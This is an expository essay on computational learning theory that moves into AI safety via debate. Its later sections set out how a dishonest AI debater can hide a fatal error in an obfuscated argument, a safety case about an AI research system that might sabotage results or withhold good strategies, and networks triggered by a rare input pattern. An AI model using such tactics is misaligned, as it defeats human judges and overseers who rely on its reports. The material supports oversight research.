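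We can therefore remove the server, feed the user empty replies and take its answer. This gives a randomised procedure that solves a PSPACE-complete problem in polynomial time. The same reasoning applies to any user whose running time grows subexponentially with the length of the password.

BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomised procedure can solve in polynomial time with a bounded chance of error on every input. The user could solve these problems alone, so if a user could beat enumeration, PSPACE would equal BPP. Every problem in NP would then have a fast randomised method. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Complexity and Lean*, recall a proof by Lautemann that any BPP question can take the form "is there a z such that, for every y, some easily checked condition holds?" If PSPACE equalled BPP, every game with polynomially many moves would therefore reduce to a game with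 one move for each side. Hardly any theorist expects this, but PSPACE ≠ BPP is still an unproven hardness assumption here.

Goldreich and colleagues prove a version without this assumption, for goals in which no user can make any progress with a silent server. They count errors, which are rounds that the referee judges a failure or that begin an overlong wait for a verdict. For every user and every length l, some l-bit password causes at least 2^((l−3)/2) errors, or about 370,000 for 40 bits. If the referee judges every round a failure until the user finds the password, the bound rises to 2^(l−2), or about 275 billion for 40 bits.

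Suppose the server takes a millisecond to respond to each guess at a 40-bit password. There are about 1.1 trillion possibilities, so the search takes about 35 years in the worst case and half that on average. A faster computer would not help, because it would still have to wait for the server after each guess. By contrast, a computer that could test a billion 40-bit encryption keys a second without a server would get through all of them in 18 minutes. The universal user would take even longer than the password search, because it starts without the information that it needs a password and has to try every other kind of strategy as well.

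The guarantee has practical value when a short strategy works, but loses it once the strategy needs more than a few dozen bits. At the same speed, trying all 20-bit passwords takes about 17 minutes, and choosing between two known printer formats takes almost no time. In an endless goal, the user also searches only once per server, because it keeps a strategy that works. Goldreich and colleagues "do not recommend actually implementing" their solutions, which they regard as proofs of feasibility.

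Juba and Sudan (2011) question whether the password example should count against universal users. A server may have a password for security, or to discourage frivolous users. Its designer then intended the search to take time 2ᵐ, and nobody should expect a protocol that breaks in quickly. Juba and Sudan would be content with a user that is efficient only when the server "was not designed to keep us out in the first place".

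The definition of helpfulness does not distinguish a password meant to keep users out from an arbitrary convention. Juba and Sudan point out that PostScript printers expect files to begin with "%!PS-Adobe", a header that works like a password although nobody chose it for that purpose. Its ten characters take up 80 bits, and a user guessing blindly at one try per millisecond could need 38 trillion years to find them. Any faster user has to rely on assumptions that the general theorem does not make. Juba and Sudan measure how closely the user's and server's beliefs about sensible strategies agree. Juba and Vempala, in *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals Is Equivalent to On-Line Learning*, restrict the goals and strategies so that the user can learn from its failures.

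## Learning that needs few examples but infeasible time

A wrong password guess eliminates one candidate, while a single labelled example may eliminate half of a learner's remaining candidate rules. A modest number of examples can therefore single out a good rule among 2¹⁰⁰⁰, but the learner may still have no feasible way to find it.

### Probably approximately correct learning

Leslie Valiant proposed the standard model of learning from examples in 1984. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, illustrates it with a child who learns to recognise dogs from pictures that an adult labels. An unknown target function f labels each input x as 0 or 1, and inputs come independently from an unknown probability distribution D. The learner sees m pairs (x, f(x)) and outputs a hypothesis h. The error of h is the probability that h(x) differs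 from f(x) for a new input x from D.

A learner is probably approximately correct (PAC) for a class of functions if, for every target function in the class and every distribution over inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ it outputs a hypothesis h with error at most ε. The ε allows for rare inputs that never appeared among the examples, and the δ allows for an unrepresentative sample. An efficient learner must run in polynomial time. Its hypothesis must also run in polynomial time, because otherwise the learner could output the raw examples and leave the search for a function that fits them to whoever wanted a prediction.

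Suppose that a finite class H contains the target, and that the learner outputs any hypothesis in H that agrees with all m examples. The number of examples it needs follows in three steps:

1. A hypothesis with error above ε agrees with one random example with probability less than 1 − ε. It agrees with all m with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. There are at most |H| such hypotheses, so the probability that any of them agrees with all the examples is less than |H| × e^(−εm).
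3. This is at most δ if m is at least (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

For 2¹⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses, ln |H| is about 693. With ε and δ both at 0.01, ln(1/δ) is about 4.6, so the learner needs 100 × 697.8, or about 70,000 examples. Checking every hypothesis against them takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ trials, about 10³⁰¹. Doubling the number of hypotheses adds about 69 examples and doubles the number of trials.

Testing one hypothesis takes little computation. By the first step, a hypothesis with an error above 1 per cent has less than a 1 per cent chance of classifying all of 461 fresh examples correctly. Only the search for a hypothesis worth testing is infeasible. Servedio notes that the bound applies even to the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which a brute-force learner could learn from polynomially many examples.

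A large class can also be easy to search. A conjunction is a rule that, for each feature, requires it to be present, requires it to be absent or ignores it, so 631 features allow 3⁶³¹ conjunctions, or about 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Valiant's learner starts with all 1,262 possible conditions, two per feature. For each example labeled 1, it deletes every condition the example violates. The remaining conditions always include the true ones, so the rule they form agrees with every example. Processing 70,000 examples takes fewer than 90 million checks.

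### The halving algorithm

In online learning, which has no separate training phase, the learner receives an input in each round, predicts its label and finds out whether the prediction was right. Juba and Vempala define the mistake bound as the largest number of errors the learner can make, over every target in the class and every sequence of inputs. The bound doesn't depend on a probability distribution, so it holds even if an adversary picks the inputs.

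The halving algorithm keeps every hypothesis that agrees with the labels so far and predicts the label that most of them predict. Each wrong prediction therefore eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses. If one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ starting hypotheses is correct, the algorithm makes at most 1,000 mistakes, because only the correct one could remain after that many. But even the first prediction requires counting 2¹⁰⁰⁰ votes, which is infeasible, so the mistake bound has no practical use.

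In 1988 Dana Angluin gave a simple way to turn online learners into PAC learners. It works for any online learner that changes its hypothesis only after a mistake, and other learners are easy to adapt. Suppose the learner makes at most M mistakes. We test its current hypothesis on fresh random examples. If the hypothesis gets one wrong, we give that example to the learner and test its next hypothesis. If the hypothesis gets (1/ε) × ln((M + 1)/δ) examples right in a row, we output it. We test at most M + 1 hypotheses, so the chance that one with error above ε passes is at most δ. For M = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.01, a hypothesis must get about 1,150 examples right in a row, and the whole procedure needs at most about 1.15 million examples.

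An efficient online learner with a polynomial mistake bound therefore yields an efficient PAC learner, so a class with no efficient PAC learner has no such online learner either.

### Parity with and without noise

A parity function returns 1 if an odd number of the bits in some hidden subset of the input are 1, and 0 otherwise. For inputs of 1,000 bits there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ parity functions, yet a computer can learn any one of them quickly by solving equations. Let sᵢ be 1 if bit i belongs to the hidden subset and 0 otherwise. Suppose the input 110 has label 1, 011 has label 0 and 010 has label 1. These examples give the equations s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 0 and s₂ = 1, where an even sum counts as 0 and an odd sum as 1. The solution is s₁ = 0, s₂ = 1 and s₃ = 1, so the hidden subset consists of bits 2 and 3.

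Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school of adding equations to remove unknowns, solves such systems in general. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) gives its running time as about m × n² steps for m equations in n unknowns, which is cubic in n when m is close to n. With 70,000 examples of 1,000 bits each, that is 70 billion steps, which take a little over a minute at a billion steps a second.

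If each label is wrong with probability 10 per cent, adding equations also adds their errors. The sum of 20 noisy equations is wrong 49.4 per cent of the time, which makes it almost worthless. Elimination on 1,000 unknowns adds together far more than 20 equations.

If the inputs are uniformly random, a learner that could try all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ parities on 10,000 examples would still almost certainly find the right one. The true parity agrees with about 90 per cent of the labels, and every other parity agrees with about half. The chance that any of the wrong parities agrees with even 70 per cent of them is below 10⁻⁴⁶.

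The fastest known method for learning parity with noise (LPN) at a constant noise rate takes 2^(O(n / log n)) steps. It also needs a comparable number of examples, and with only slightly more than n examples the exponent rises to O(n / log log n), according to *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). If n is 1,000 and the hidden constant is 1, the faster method takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps. In September 2026, *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* still listed a polynomial-time method as an open question, and nobody has found one for quantum computers either.

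Most researchers believe that no such method exists, and cryptographers have designed encryption schemes that rely on that belief. But the theoretical support is weaker than for learning with errors (LWE), a similar problem that uses remainders modulo a larger number instead of odd and even, and adds a small error to each equation. An algorithm that solved random LWE instances would also solve the hardest instances of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The known results of this kind for noisy parity are much more limited. In June, Aggarwal and colleagues extended them to the low noise rates that public-key encryption needs, but their proof requires a new assumption that nobody seems to have studied independently.

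Michael Kearns proved a related result that needs no hardness assumption. He considered learners that never see individual examples and can only ask for approximate averages over the distribution, such as how often the label is 1 when the third bit is 1. Any class that such a learner can learn efficiently can also be learned efficiently from noisy labels. But no efficient learner of this type can learn parities, even without noise.

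### What the hardness results assume

If P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could find a small circuit that agreed with the examples whenever one existed, so learning would be easy for every class discussed here. Proofs that learning is hard therefore need some assumption. Kearns and Valiant were the first to use cryptographic assumptions in detail, in the late 1980s, and Michael Kharitonov followed in 1993. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) extends the approach to decision trees, which classify an input by testing one variable at a time. *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) relies on NP-hardness instead.

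| Result | Hard to learn | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Valiant | Boolean formulas, finite automata and shallow threshold circuits (a simple kind of neural network) | RSA is hard to invert, or certain numbers are hard to factor |
| Kharitonov | Constant-depth circuits, even with uniformly random inputs and a learner that may ask for labels of its choice | Factoring takes more than 2^(nᶜ) steps for some c > 0 |
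| Vardi | Decision trees on N variables with at most N leaves | LWE takes more than 2^(nᶜ) steps for some c > 1/2 |
| Hirahara | Short programs, if the hypothesis must be nearly as short | No fast randomised method solves every problem in NP |

In the cryptographic results, the function to be learned is decryption with a secret key. In public-key encryption, anyone can produce as many labelled examples as they like by encrypting random bits and pairing each ciphertext with its plaintext. If the key has 1,000 bits, the finite-class bound implies that 70,000 pairs contain enough information to decrypt 99 per cent of further messages. But an efficient learner would break the cipher, whatever the form of its hypothesis, because an attacker could use any program that decrypts.

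The proof also requires that decryption belong to the class. Vardi replaces each ciphertext with long tables that list a partial result for every possible value of each block of the key. The true key determines which few entries matter, so decryption is a junta, a function that depends on only a few of its many variables. For a function of 10 unknown variables out of 1,000, 77,000 examples are enough to learn it, but brute force tries about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of variables. A learner that can choose which inputs to have labeled avoids this search. Servedio describes how such a learner can take two inputs with different labels and use binary search to find a variable that matters.

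Quantum computers could factor large numbers efficiently, so the factoring results don't apply to quantum learners. LWE appears to resist quantum attack. Anthropic recently found a quantum algorithm for some structured versions, but the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports no improved attack on the unstructured version that Vardi uses.

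NP-hardness results rest on a weaker and safer assumption, but they prove less. For example, Leonard Pitt and Valiant proved that it is NP-hard to learn rules of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a conjunction, if the hypothesis must have the same form. But any such rule can be written as an "and" of "or" conditions with three features each. With 100 features there are at most 8 million of these conditions, and Valiant's elimination method learns which ones to keep, so the hardness comes entirely from restricting the form of the hypothesis.

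Hirahara allows any program as a hypothesis and restricts only its length. He proved that it is NP-hard to tell whether some fast program of s bits predicts every label correctly or every program of up to s × n^ε bits does barely better than a coin toss, where ε shrinks slowly as n grows. Ker-I Ko had shown in the early 1990s that no relativizing proof could establish such a result.

In the first case the short program computes a parity, so Gaussian elimination easily finds a rule that predicts every label. Only compressing that rule into a short program is hard, so the theorem does not show that prediction is hard. Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao found that the usual kinds of reduction cannot prove that prediction is NP-hard unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

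### Universal search applied to learning

Nakkiran (2021), in *Turing-Universal Learners with Optimal Scaling Laws*, adapts Levin's search to learning. Levin needed a way to check solutions, and Nakkiran observes that held-out examples can do this job for predictors. Given n examples and a time limit of T(n) steps, the universal learner works as follows:

1. List the first log n programs.
2. Run each one on 99 per cent of the examples for at most T(n) steps, and keep the predictor it outputs, if any.
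3. Estimate each predictor's error on the remaining 1 per cent, and output the best.

Let G(n) be the expected error of some other learner that runs within the time limit T(n). Once n is large enough, the universal learner's expected error is at most G(0.99n) + 15 × √(log log n / n). If the other learner's error falls like n^(−α) for some α below 1/2, the universal learner's error falls at least as fast. This holds for every distribution, and the universal learner's running time exceeds T(n) only by logarithmic factors.

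The condition on n makes the guarantee useless in practice. The learner tries the kth program in the list only when n exceeds about 2ᵏ, and a program of l bits can be around number 2ˡ. With a trillion examples, the learner tries about 40 programs, none longer than 5 bits. To be sure of trying all 10-bit programs, it would need more than 2¹⁰²⁴ examples. Nakkiran remarks that the learner will eventually match a fine-tuned copy of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, because it will eventually try a program that contains that model's exact weights, which take up trillions of bits.

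This design keeps the running time low but requires an impractically large number of examples. Other designs need few examples but infeasible time. For instance, about 140,000 held-out examples would be enough to estimate the errors of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ predictors to within 5 percentage points, but producing and testing that many predictors is infeasible.

The theorem is consistent with the "no free lunch" theorems, which say that every learner does badly on some distribution. In those theorems, the number of examples is fixed first, and the bad distribution can depend on it. Nakkiran instead fixes the distribution, lets the number of examples grow, and compares his learner only with other computable ones. He calls it "more of a theoretical curiosity than a practical tool" and asks how else to measure progress in learning, given that optimal asymptotic rates are so easy to obtain.

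### Why gradient training succeeds anyway

Developers train neural networks far more complex than the formulas and decision trees in the hardness results. They use gradient training, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights in the direction that reduces its average error on a batch of examples. This success does not contradict the theorems, which show only that no efficient method can learn every function in a class. The proofs rely on functions that contain secret keys, which most tasks people care about probably don't involve.

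In many real tasks, training can also build on a partly correct solution. A spam filter that has learned one suspicious word, for example, already does better than chance. With parity on uniformly random inputs, a guess that differs from the hidden subset by a single bit is right exactly half the time, so its accuracy doesn't show that it is nearly correct. A gradient is an average over examples, so Kearns's theorem suggests that training on large batches at limited precision will fail on large parities even without noise, though Gaussian elimination solves those same problems in about a minute.

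Learning time also depends on the distribution of inputs. The fastest known learner for "or"s of polynomially many conjunctions takes time exponential in roughly the cube root of n if the inputs can have any distribution. For uniformly random inputs, Servedio reports a method that takes about n^(log n) steps. A conjunction of 20 conditions is true for only about one such input in a million, so the learner can ignore long conjunctions. Large networks may also benefit from their size, just as rules with three conjunctions become easy to learn when the hypothesis can take a larger form.

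These explanations are incomplete, since developers have no theorem for predicting which real tasks gradient training can learn. Producing an answer in many small steps does not always remove the difficulty of learning. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) constructs a generator that outputs one bit at a time, using the same simple rule for each. Its last bit is a noisy parity of bits in the prompt. If noisy parity is hard to learn, some generators of this kind are too.

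Testing a trained network on fresh examples can bound its error, regardless of why training worked. But the bound covers only the average error on the distribution the test examples came from. If some type of input makes up 0.5 per cent of that distribution, a network can get every such input wrong and still have an error below 1 per cent. Its error will be much higher if those inputs become common after deployment. A network might also behave differently whenever a particular 100-bit pattern appears, and a random test would almost never include that pattern.

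Success on past tasks also does not show that training will find a good rule for a new one. The new task may be like parity, with a short solution but no sign of progress until the learner has found all of it.

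## Debate between two AI systems

Gradient training needs a score for every answer, and people cannot score answers they cannot check. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having a second AI system help people judge the answers. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a person judges which system said the most true and useful things. The debate is zero-sum, and both systems learn by playing against each other, much as programs have learned to play Go.

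For example, one system might recommend Alaska for a holiday and the other Bali. The judge may prefer Bali until the first system points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and may switch back when the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A full comparison would also cover beaches, weather and prices, but the debate follows a single line of objections and replies, and ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. If both debaters are strong, that line is evidence about all the lines they did not pursue. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they regard whether this is true in any given setting as an empirical question.

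### A weak judge with two unbounded debaters

To see how much a judge could gain, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with a polynomial-time procedure and gave both debaters unlimited computing power. They proved that such a judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, a result known as DEBATE = PSPACE. Call the system that defends an answer the prover and the one that disputes it the critic. A machine with S bits of memory has about 2ˢ possible states, so if it stops at all, it stops within about 2ˢ steps. The prover claims that the machine ends by answering yes, and the debate goes like this:

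1. The prover states what the memory holds halfway through the computation.
2. The critic disputes either the first half or the second.
3. They do the same with the disputed half, and continue until a single step remains.
4. The judge checks whether that step follows the machine's rules.

Debating a computation of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps takes only 1,000 rounds. If the claim is true, the prover can state the true contents every time, and both halves are correct. If it is false, at least one half is wrong whatever the prover states, so a critic that always picks a wrong half arrives at a wrong step. Debate cannot let the judge decide problems outside PSPACE, for the same reason that an interactive proof cannot.

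The proof still works if the machine can consult an oracle, such as a person. If the last disputed step is a question to that person, the judge asks them the same question. The theorem therefore relativizes, as Guan and colleagues note, whereas IP = PSPACE does not.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method by counting primes. There are six primes from 1 to 16, but suppose the prover claims seven. It has to divide them between the two halves of the range, so it might claim four from 1 to 8, which is true, and three from 9 to 16, which the critic disputes. The prover then claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and the critic disputes the second claim. If the prover next claims one prime from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16, the critic again disputes the second claim. The prover then has to defend either 15 or 16 as a prime, and the judge can easily see that neither is. For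 the numbers up to 2²⁰⁰, the same debate takes about 200 rounds.

However, the critic has to know the true count in each half to see which one is wrong. The best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps for numbers up to 2²⁰⁰, or trillions of years at a billion steps a second. For the hardest problems in PSPACE, every known way of playing perfectly takes exponential time. The guarantee then covers no debaters that anyone knows how to run, although the judge's part is easy. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and do not expect feasible machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

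An interactive proof needs a powerful honest party only for completeness, but a debate also needs one for soundness. A shortage of computing power therefore does more damage in a debate. If the honest critic is too weak to find the wrong half, the judge may accept a false claim.

### Debaters that run in polynomial time

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the honest side to win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the paper's most direct protocol, the prover writes out all T steps of an agreed computation, including each question it would ask a person and the answer it predicts. The critic repeats the computation and points to a wrong step. The judge looks only at that step, and consults a person if it contains a human judgment. The critic can find the error because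 the agreed computation determines what every step should be, so the prover can't arrange the argument confusingly.

The table lists the resources that three versions require, leaving out constant factors. S is the memory the computation uses, l is the length of a question to a person, and K measures how sensitive the result is to human answers. The last two versions allow cross-examination, in which the parties can question separate copies of each system and the judge reads only selected parts of the transcript.

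| Version | Each honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the computation | T log T | S log T | a fixed number |
| Full transcript | T log T | l log T | a fixed number |
| Human answers that vary | K² × T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

The third version allows for disagreement among people. At each step, the prover states the probability that a person would say yes. The two systems then jointly draw a random number, which neither controls, to choose the answer the computation uses. In a review of studies on caffeine and learning, for instance, the prover might leave out one study and predict that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If the critic disputes this, the judge asks raters and decides for the prover if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

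This works only if small errors in the probabilities do not add up to a different result. A computation is K-Lipschitz if changing the human probabilities by at most δ changes the probability of a final yes by at most about K × δ. In the worst case K is proportional to T, and the protocol saves nothing. If K stays fixed, the number of human answers does not grow with the length of the computation, but it can still be very large. For K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million answers to the one disputed question, because the judge must detect an error of 1/600 in a probability. A tighter analysis would presumably lower this number.

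The debaters also have to write out a full argument that a person could check line by line, given enough time. An AI system may know things for which any such argument would be too long to write. When the question asks for a plan or a solution, the theorem counts the honest debaters' time only once they have one, so the guarantee does not cover the time needed to find it. The model also assumes that the debaters predict human judgments very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people consistently answer some of the questions wrongly.

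### Obfuscated arguments

In a recursive debate, the prover splits a claim into subclaims and expands only the one in dispute, so the full argument doesn't have to be written out. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano tested such debates with people as debaters and judges (*Debate update*). They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this an obfuscated argument.

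A simplified example uses RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. A dishonest prover claims that the number has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The critic knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to pick a false claim in every round, it would have to factor the number.

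If the prover splits a false claim in two, then splits each part again, and so on for 20 rounds, the argument has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) elementary steps. When only one step is wrong and neither side knows which, the critic can do no better than pick at random, and it finds the error in about one debate in a million. Finding it with 95 per cent probability takes about 3.1 million debates. Checking every step once would take about a third as many checks and would be certain to find the error.

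The judge cannot reject every long argument in which each step matters, because honest arguments often look the same as dishonest ones. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, one side says that each step is very probably right, and the other says that there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano expanded less than half of each honest argument about two physics problems and already had 20 to 30 claims per argument. The largest gap between the two sides' probabilities for a final claim was about 100 per cent against 96. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim to favour the honest side.

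The dishonest debaters had a fairly general method. They looked for a subclaim that would probably be true if their answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. They argued for that subclaim, then repeated the process one level down. After enough rounds, a debater using this method is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

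Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can trust only conclusions that someone could verify with about that much power. Debate can then settle only claims in MA, rather than all of PSPACE. MA is the class of claims with a written proof that a randomised polynomial-time verifier can check. They admitted that the factoring example is easy to guard against, since an honest debater can explain that factoring is hard, but they saw no similar way to expose the arguments about physics.

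### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a protocol in which the critic no longer has to find the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give a corrected version. The critic becomes an estimator, which only assigns probabilities:

1. The prover answers the question yes or no. The estimator states the probability that the true answer is yes, and the prover earns a small reward if a random draw with that probability matches its answer.
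2. The prover splits the question into q subquestions, whose answers determine the original answer by an agreed rule. It also says whether the estimator's last probability was too high, too low or about right.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for all combinations of answers to the subquestions.
4. The judge's program draws one combination at random from these probabilities, applies the rule and compares the result with the estimator's earlier probability. The prover gains if the difference is in the direction it named and loses if it is in the opposite direction.
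5. The prover chooses a subquestion, and the debate continues with that one.
6. After d rounds a person answers the last subquestion, and the prover's final gain or loss depends on how far the estimator was from that answer.

The game between the prover and the estimator is zero-sum. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, so an honest prover that eventually catches the estimator in an error recovers all its earlier losses.

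If one of a dishonest prover's 1,000 subclaims is false and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which, the estimator can give each subclaim a 1-in-1,000 chance of being false. The subclaim the prover chooses is almost certainly true, so the estimator's probability is off by only 0.001 and the prover gains almost nothing.

An honest prover can face the same response. If 1,000 subclaims are all true and the conclusion needs every one of them, an estimator that doubts each slightly can cast serious doubt on the conclusion while staying nearly right about each subclaim. The protocol cannot distinguish this case from the dishonest one, and it rejects both. An honest prover is guaranteed to win only if its argument is one where small doubts about the subclaims do not add up to serious doubt about the conclusion.

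With such an argument, the honest prover can expect a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any estimator. The soundness theorem covers all arguments. For every prover, some estimator keeps the prover's average reward below p/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where p is the probability that the prover answers correctly and η is a small error. A developer could therefore use the prover's average reward to judge whether training had worked.

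The theorem describes the estimator as needing only slightly more computation than the prover because it treats q as a constant. The bound on the estimator's size is proportional to q × 2³ᑫ × n × d² / η², and each unit may involve a call to the prover. With 10 subclaims per round, three rounds, ρ = 4 and a target of 95 per cent correct answers, this comes to about 6 × 10¹⁹, even without n and the hidden constant. The full argument has only 1,000 elementary claims, so checking them all would take far less computation. A larger argument does not easily change this. The bound can fall below the qᵈ elementary claims only if q exceeds ρ², because η has to shrink with ρᵈ. When ρ is 4, that requires at least 17 subclaims per round, which puts the factor 2³ᑫ above 10¹⁵.

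These figures are upper limits from a proof, and a trained estimator might need much less. But the proof gives no feasible way to find one, because its construction uses gradient descent with the true answers at every step, and computing them takes exponential time. In its agenda, UK AISI asks researchers to replace this exponential-time algorithm or prove it unavoidable.

### When an argument is stable

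Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the condition on honest arguments ρ-stability. Let z be the list of true answers to the subquestions, and f the rule that turns them into a conclusion. Consider any random list z′ in which each answer, taken on its own, differs from the true one with probability at most ε. The step is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every such z′,

Pr[f(z′) ≠ f(z)] ≤ ρ × ε.

The errors in z′ may depend on one another in any way. The 2025 version of the definition used conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the mistake.

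The smallest possible ρ depends on the rule and on how clear the evidence is. For 99 subclaims it works out as follows:

| Rule | True subclaims | Smallest ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true | 99 of 99 | 99 |
| A majority must be true | 50 of 99 | 50 |
| A majority must be true | 66 of 99 | 3.9 |
| A majority must be true | 99 of 99 | 2.0 |

In the third row, at least 17 of the 66 true subclaims must change to reverse the majority. Changing a random 17 of them changes each with probability 17/66 and always reverses the conclusion, so ρ is 66/17.

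The stability condition is plausible for a question that many separate pieces of evidence answer in the same way, such as whether most studies support a drug, but not for a mathematical proof, a chain of deductions or a computer program in which any error is fatal. The standard way to split a computation is to claim that both halves are correct. This gives q = 2 and ρ = 2, so ρᵈ equals the number of steps and stability brings no advantage over checking every step.

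Stability also has to hold at every level. A conclusion may rest stably on a majority of studies, yet each study may be sound only if its sampling, measurements and statistics are all right. Even a low ρ compounds quickly. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the factor is 1,024, so a 0.1 per cent error rate in the elementary answers could overturn the conclusion without violating the condition.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should distrust any conclusion that depends precisely on many imprecise judgments. This is reasonable where the judgments are imprecise, but many exact arguments are correct even though they are fragile. For such arguments, they suggest using machine-checked proofs for the mathematical subclaims and debate for the rest.

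### Random choice instead of search

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee for the same stable problems with a simpler protocol. The prover splits its claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. The critic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to these answers. If the sensitivity is above ρ, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the critic chooses a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate moves to that subclaim. After d rounds, a person checks the last subclaim.

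Their measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, which comes from earlier work on query complexity and is equivalent to ρ-stability. The critic gives each subclaim a weight so that every set of changes that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and it minimizes the sum of all the weights, which is the sensitivity. If the prover's conclusion is false, its wrong answers form one of these sets, so a critic that picks subclaims in proportion to their weights picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

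Over d rounds, the chance of catching a false claim is at least 1/ρᵈ. An argument with 99 subclaims per step and five levels has about 9.5 billion elementary claims. If ρ is 4, each debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1 in 1,024, so about 3,070 debates are enough to catch it with 95 per cent probability. For the obfuscated argument with 2²⁰ steps, ρᵈ is also 2²⁰, so the protocol saves no work compared with checking every step.

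The guarantee holds for each question, whereas the older prover-estimator debate gives one only on average. Honest play is also the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's winning strategy depends on the prover's, which makes training harder.

Li and colleagues also show that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box. They consider arguments in which every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and every elementary claim corresponds to a different question. For any checker that asks m questions, some change to the human answers reverses the conclusion but changes the checker's probability of accepting by at most m/ρᵈ. A checker that is right 90 per cent of the time therefore needs at least 0.8 × ρᵈ questions, or about 820 in the example above.

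The critic in this protocol never has to judge whether a subclaim is true, so an ordinary program could serve as the critic when the rule is simple. This avoids obfuscation, but it also makes no use of what the critic knows about the subject. Li and colleagues ask whether a critic that can solve the same problems as the prover could beat the limit by exploiting the prover's computational limits.

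### How much the judge has to read

Human time may be the scarcest resource in training. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge must read. Suppose the disputed computation is a circuit with a billion gates. The prover writes down the value of every gate, and the critic names a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the 30 bits of that gate's number, the gate's value and the values of its two inputs, 33 bits in all.

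A debate over a circuit with s gates requires at most log₂ s + 3 bits. Every problem that a polynomial-time judge can settle by debate needs only a number of bits proportional to log n, and a function that depends on all n bits of its input needs at least log₂ n. These results reduce the judge's work, which was already fairly small, but they still assume all-powerful debaters, whose computation is infeasible.

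They are also compatible with the lower bound of ρᵈ questions, which counts both the critic's and the judge's questions to the human oracle. If the critic can predict human answers without asking, a single human answer may be enough. The critic then has to search up to qᵈ elementary claims for the wrong one.

If the honest critic in a debate runs in polynomial time and needs no secret information, a judge with that much time can run the critic itself, so the second AI system is in principle unnecessary. The judge still accepts true claims, because the honest prover beats every critic, and still rejects false ones, because the honest critic beats every prover. This turns the debate into an argument with a single prover and a slower verifier. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) uses a reduction of this kind to extend an impossibility result from single provers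 to debates.

In such cases the critic can greatly reduce a polynomial-time judge's work, though it doesn't let the judge settle any additional questions. This reduction requires at least one of the two systems to play honestly. Guan and colleagues regard this as a strong assumption, because oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any available AI system can be trusted. Chen and colleagues avoid the assumption by using a single prover, but only for computations or oracles with special structure.

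### What the safety case assumes about training

A theorem about the best strategies in a game does not establish which strategies training will produce. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to close that gap. In a safety case, a developer argues step by step, citing evidence, that a system will be safe enough where it is going to be used. This one concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results.

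The system works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, sends back a paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. They continue to train it by debate while it is in use. This setting is meant to ensure that a few wrong answers cannot do serious harm, so the argument needs only a low error rate. The main assumptions, with the evidence that Buhl and colleagues put forward for each, are these:

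| Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Feasible debaters exist that play the game almost optimally | A mathematical proof for the chosen protocol |
| Training has settled down | Diminishing returns, and outputs that look reasonable |
| Training can find near-optimal play in a realistic time | Weak: fast algorithms for much simpler games |
| The system has not held back good strategies | No reliable method yet |
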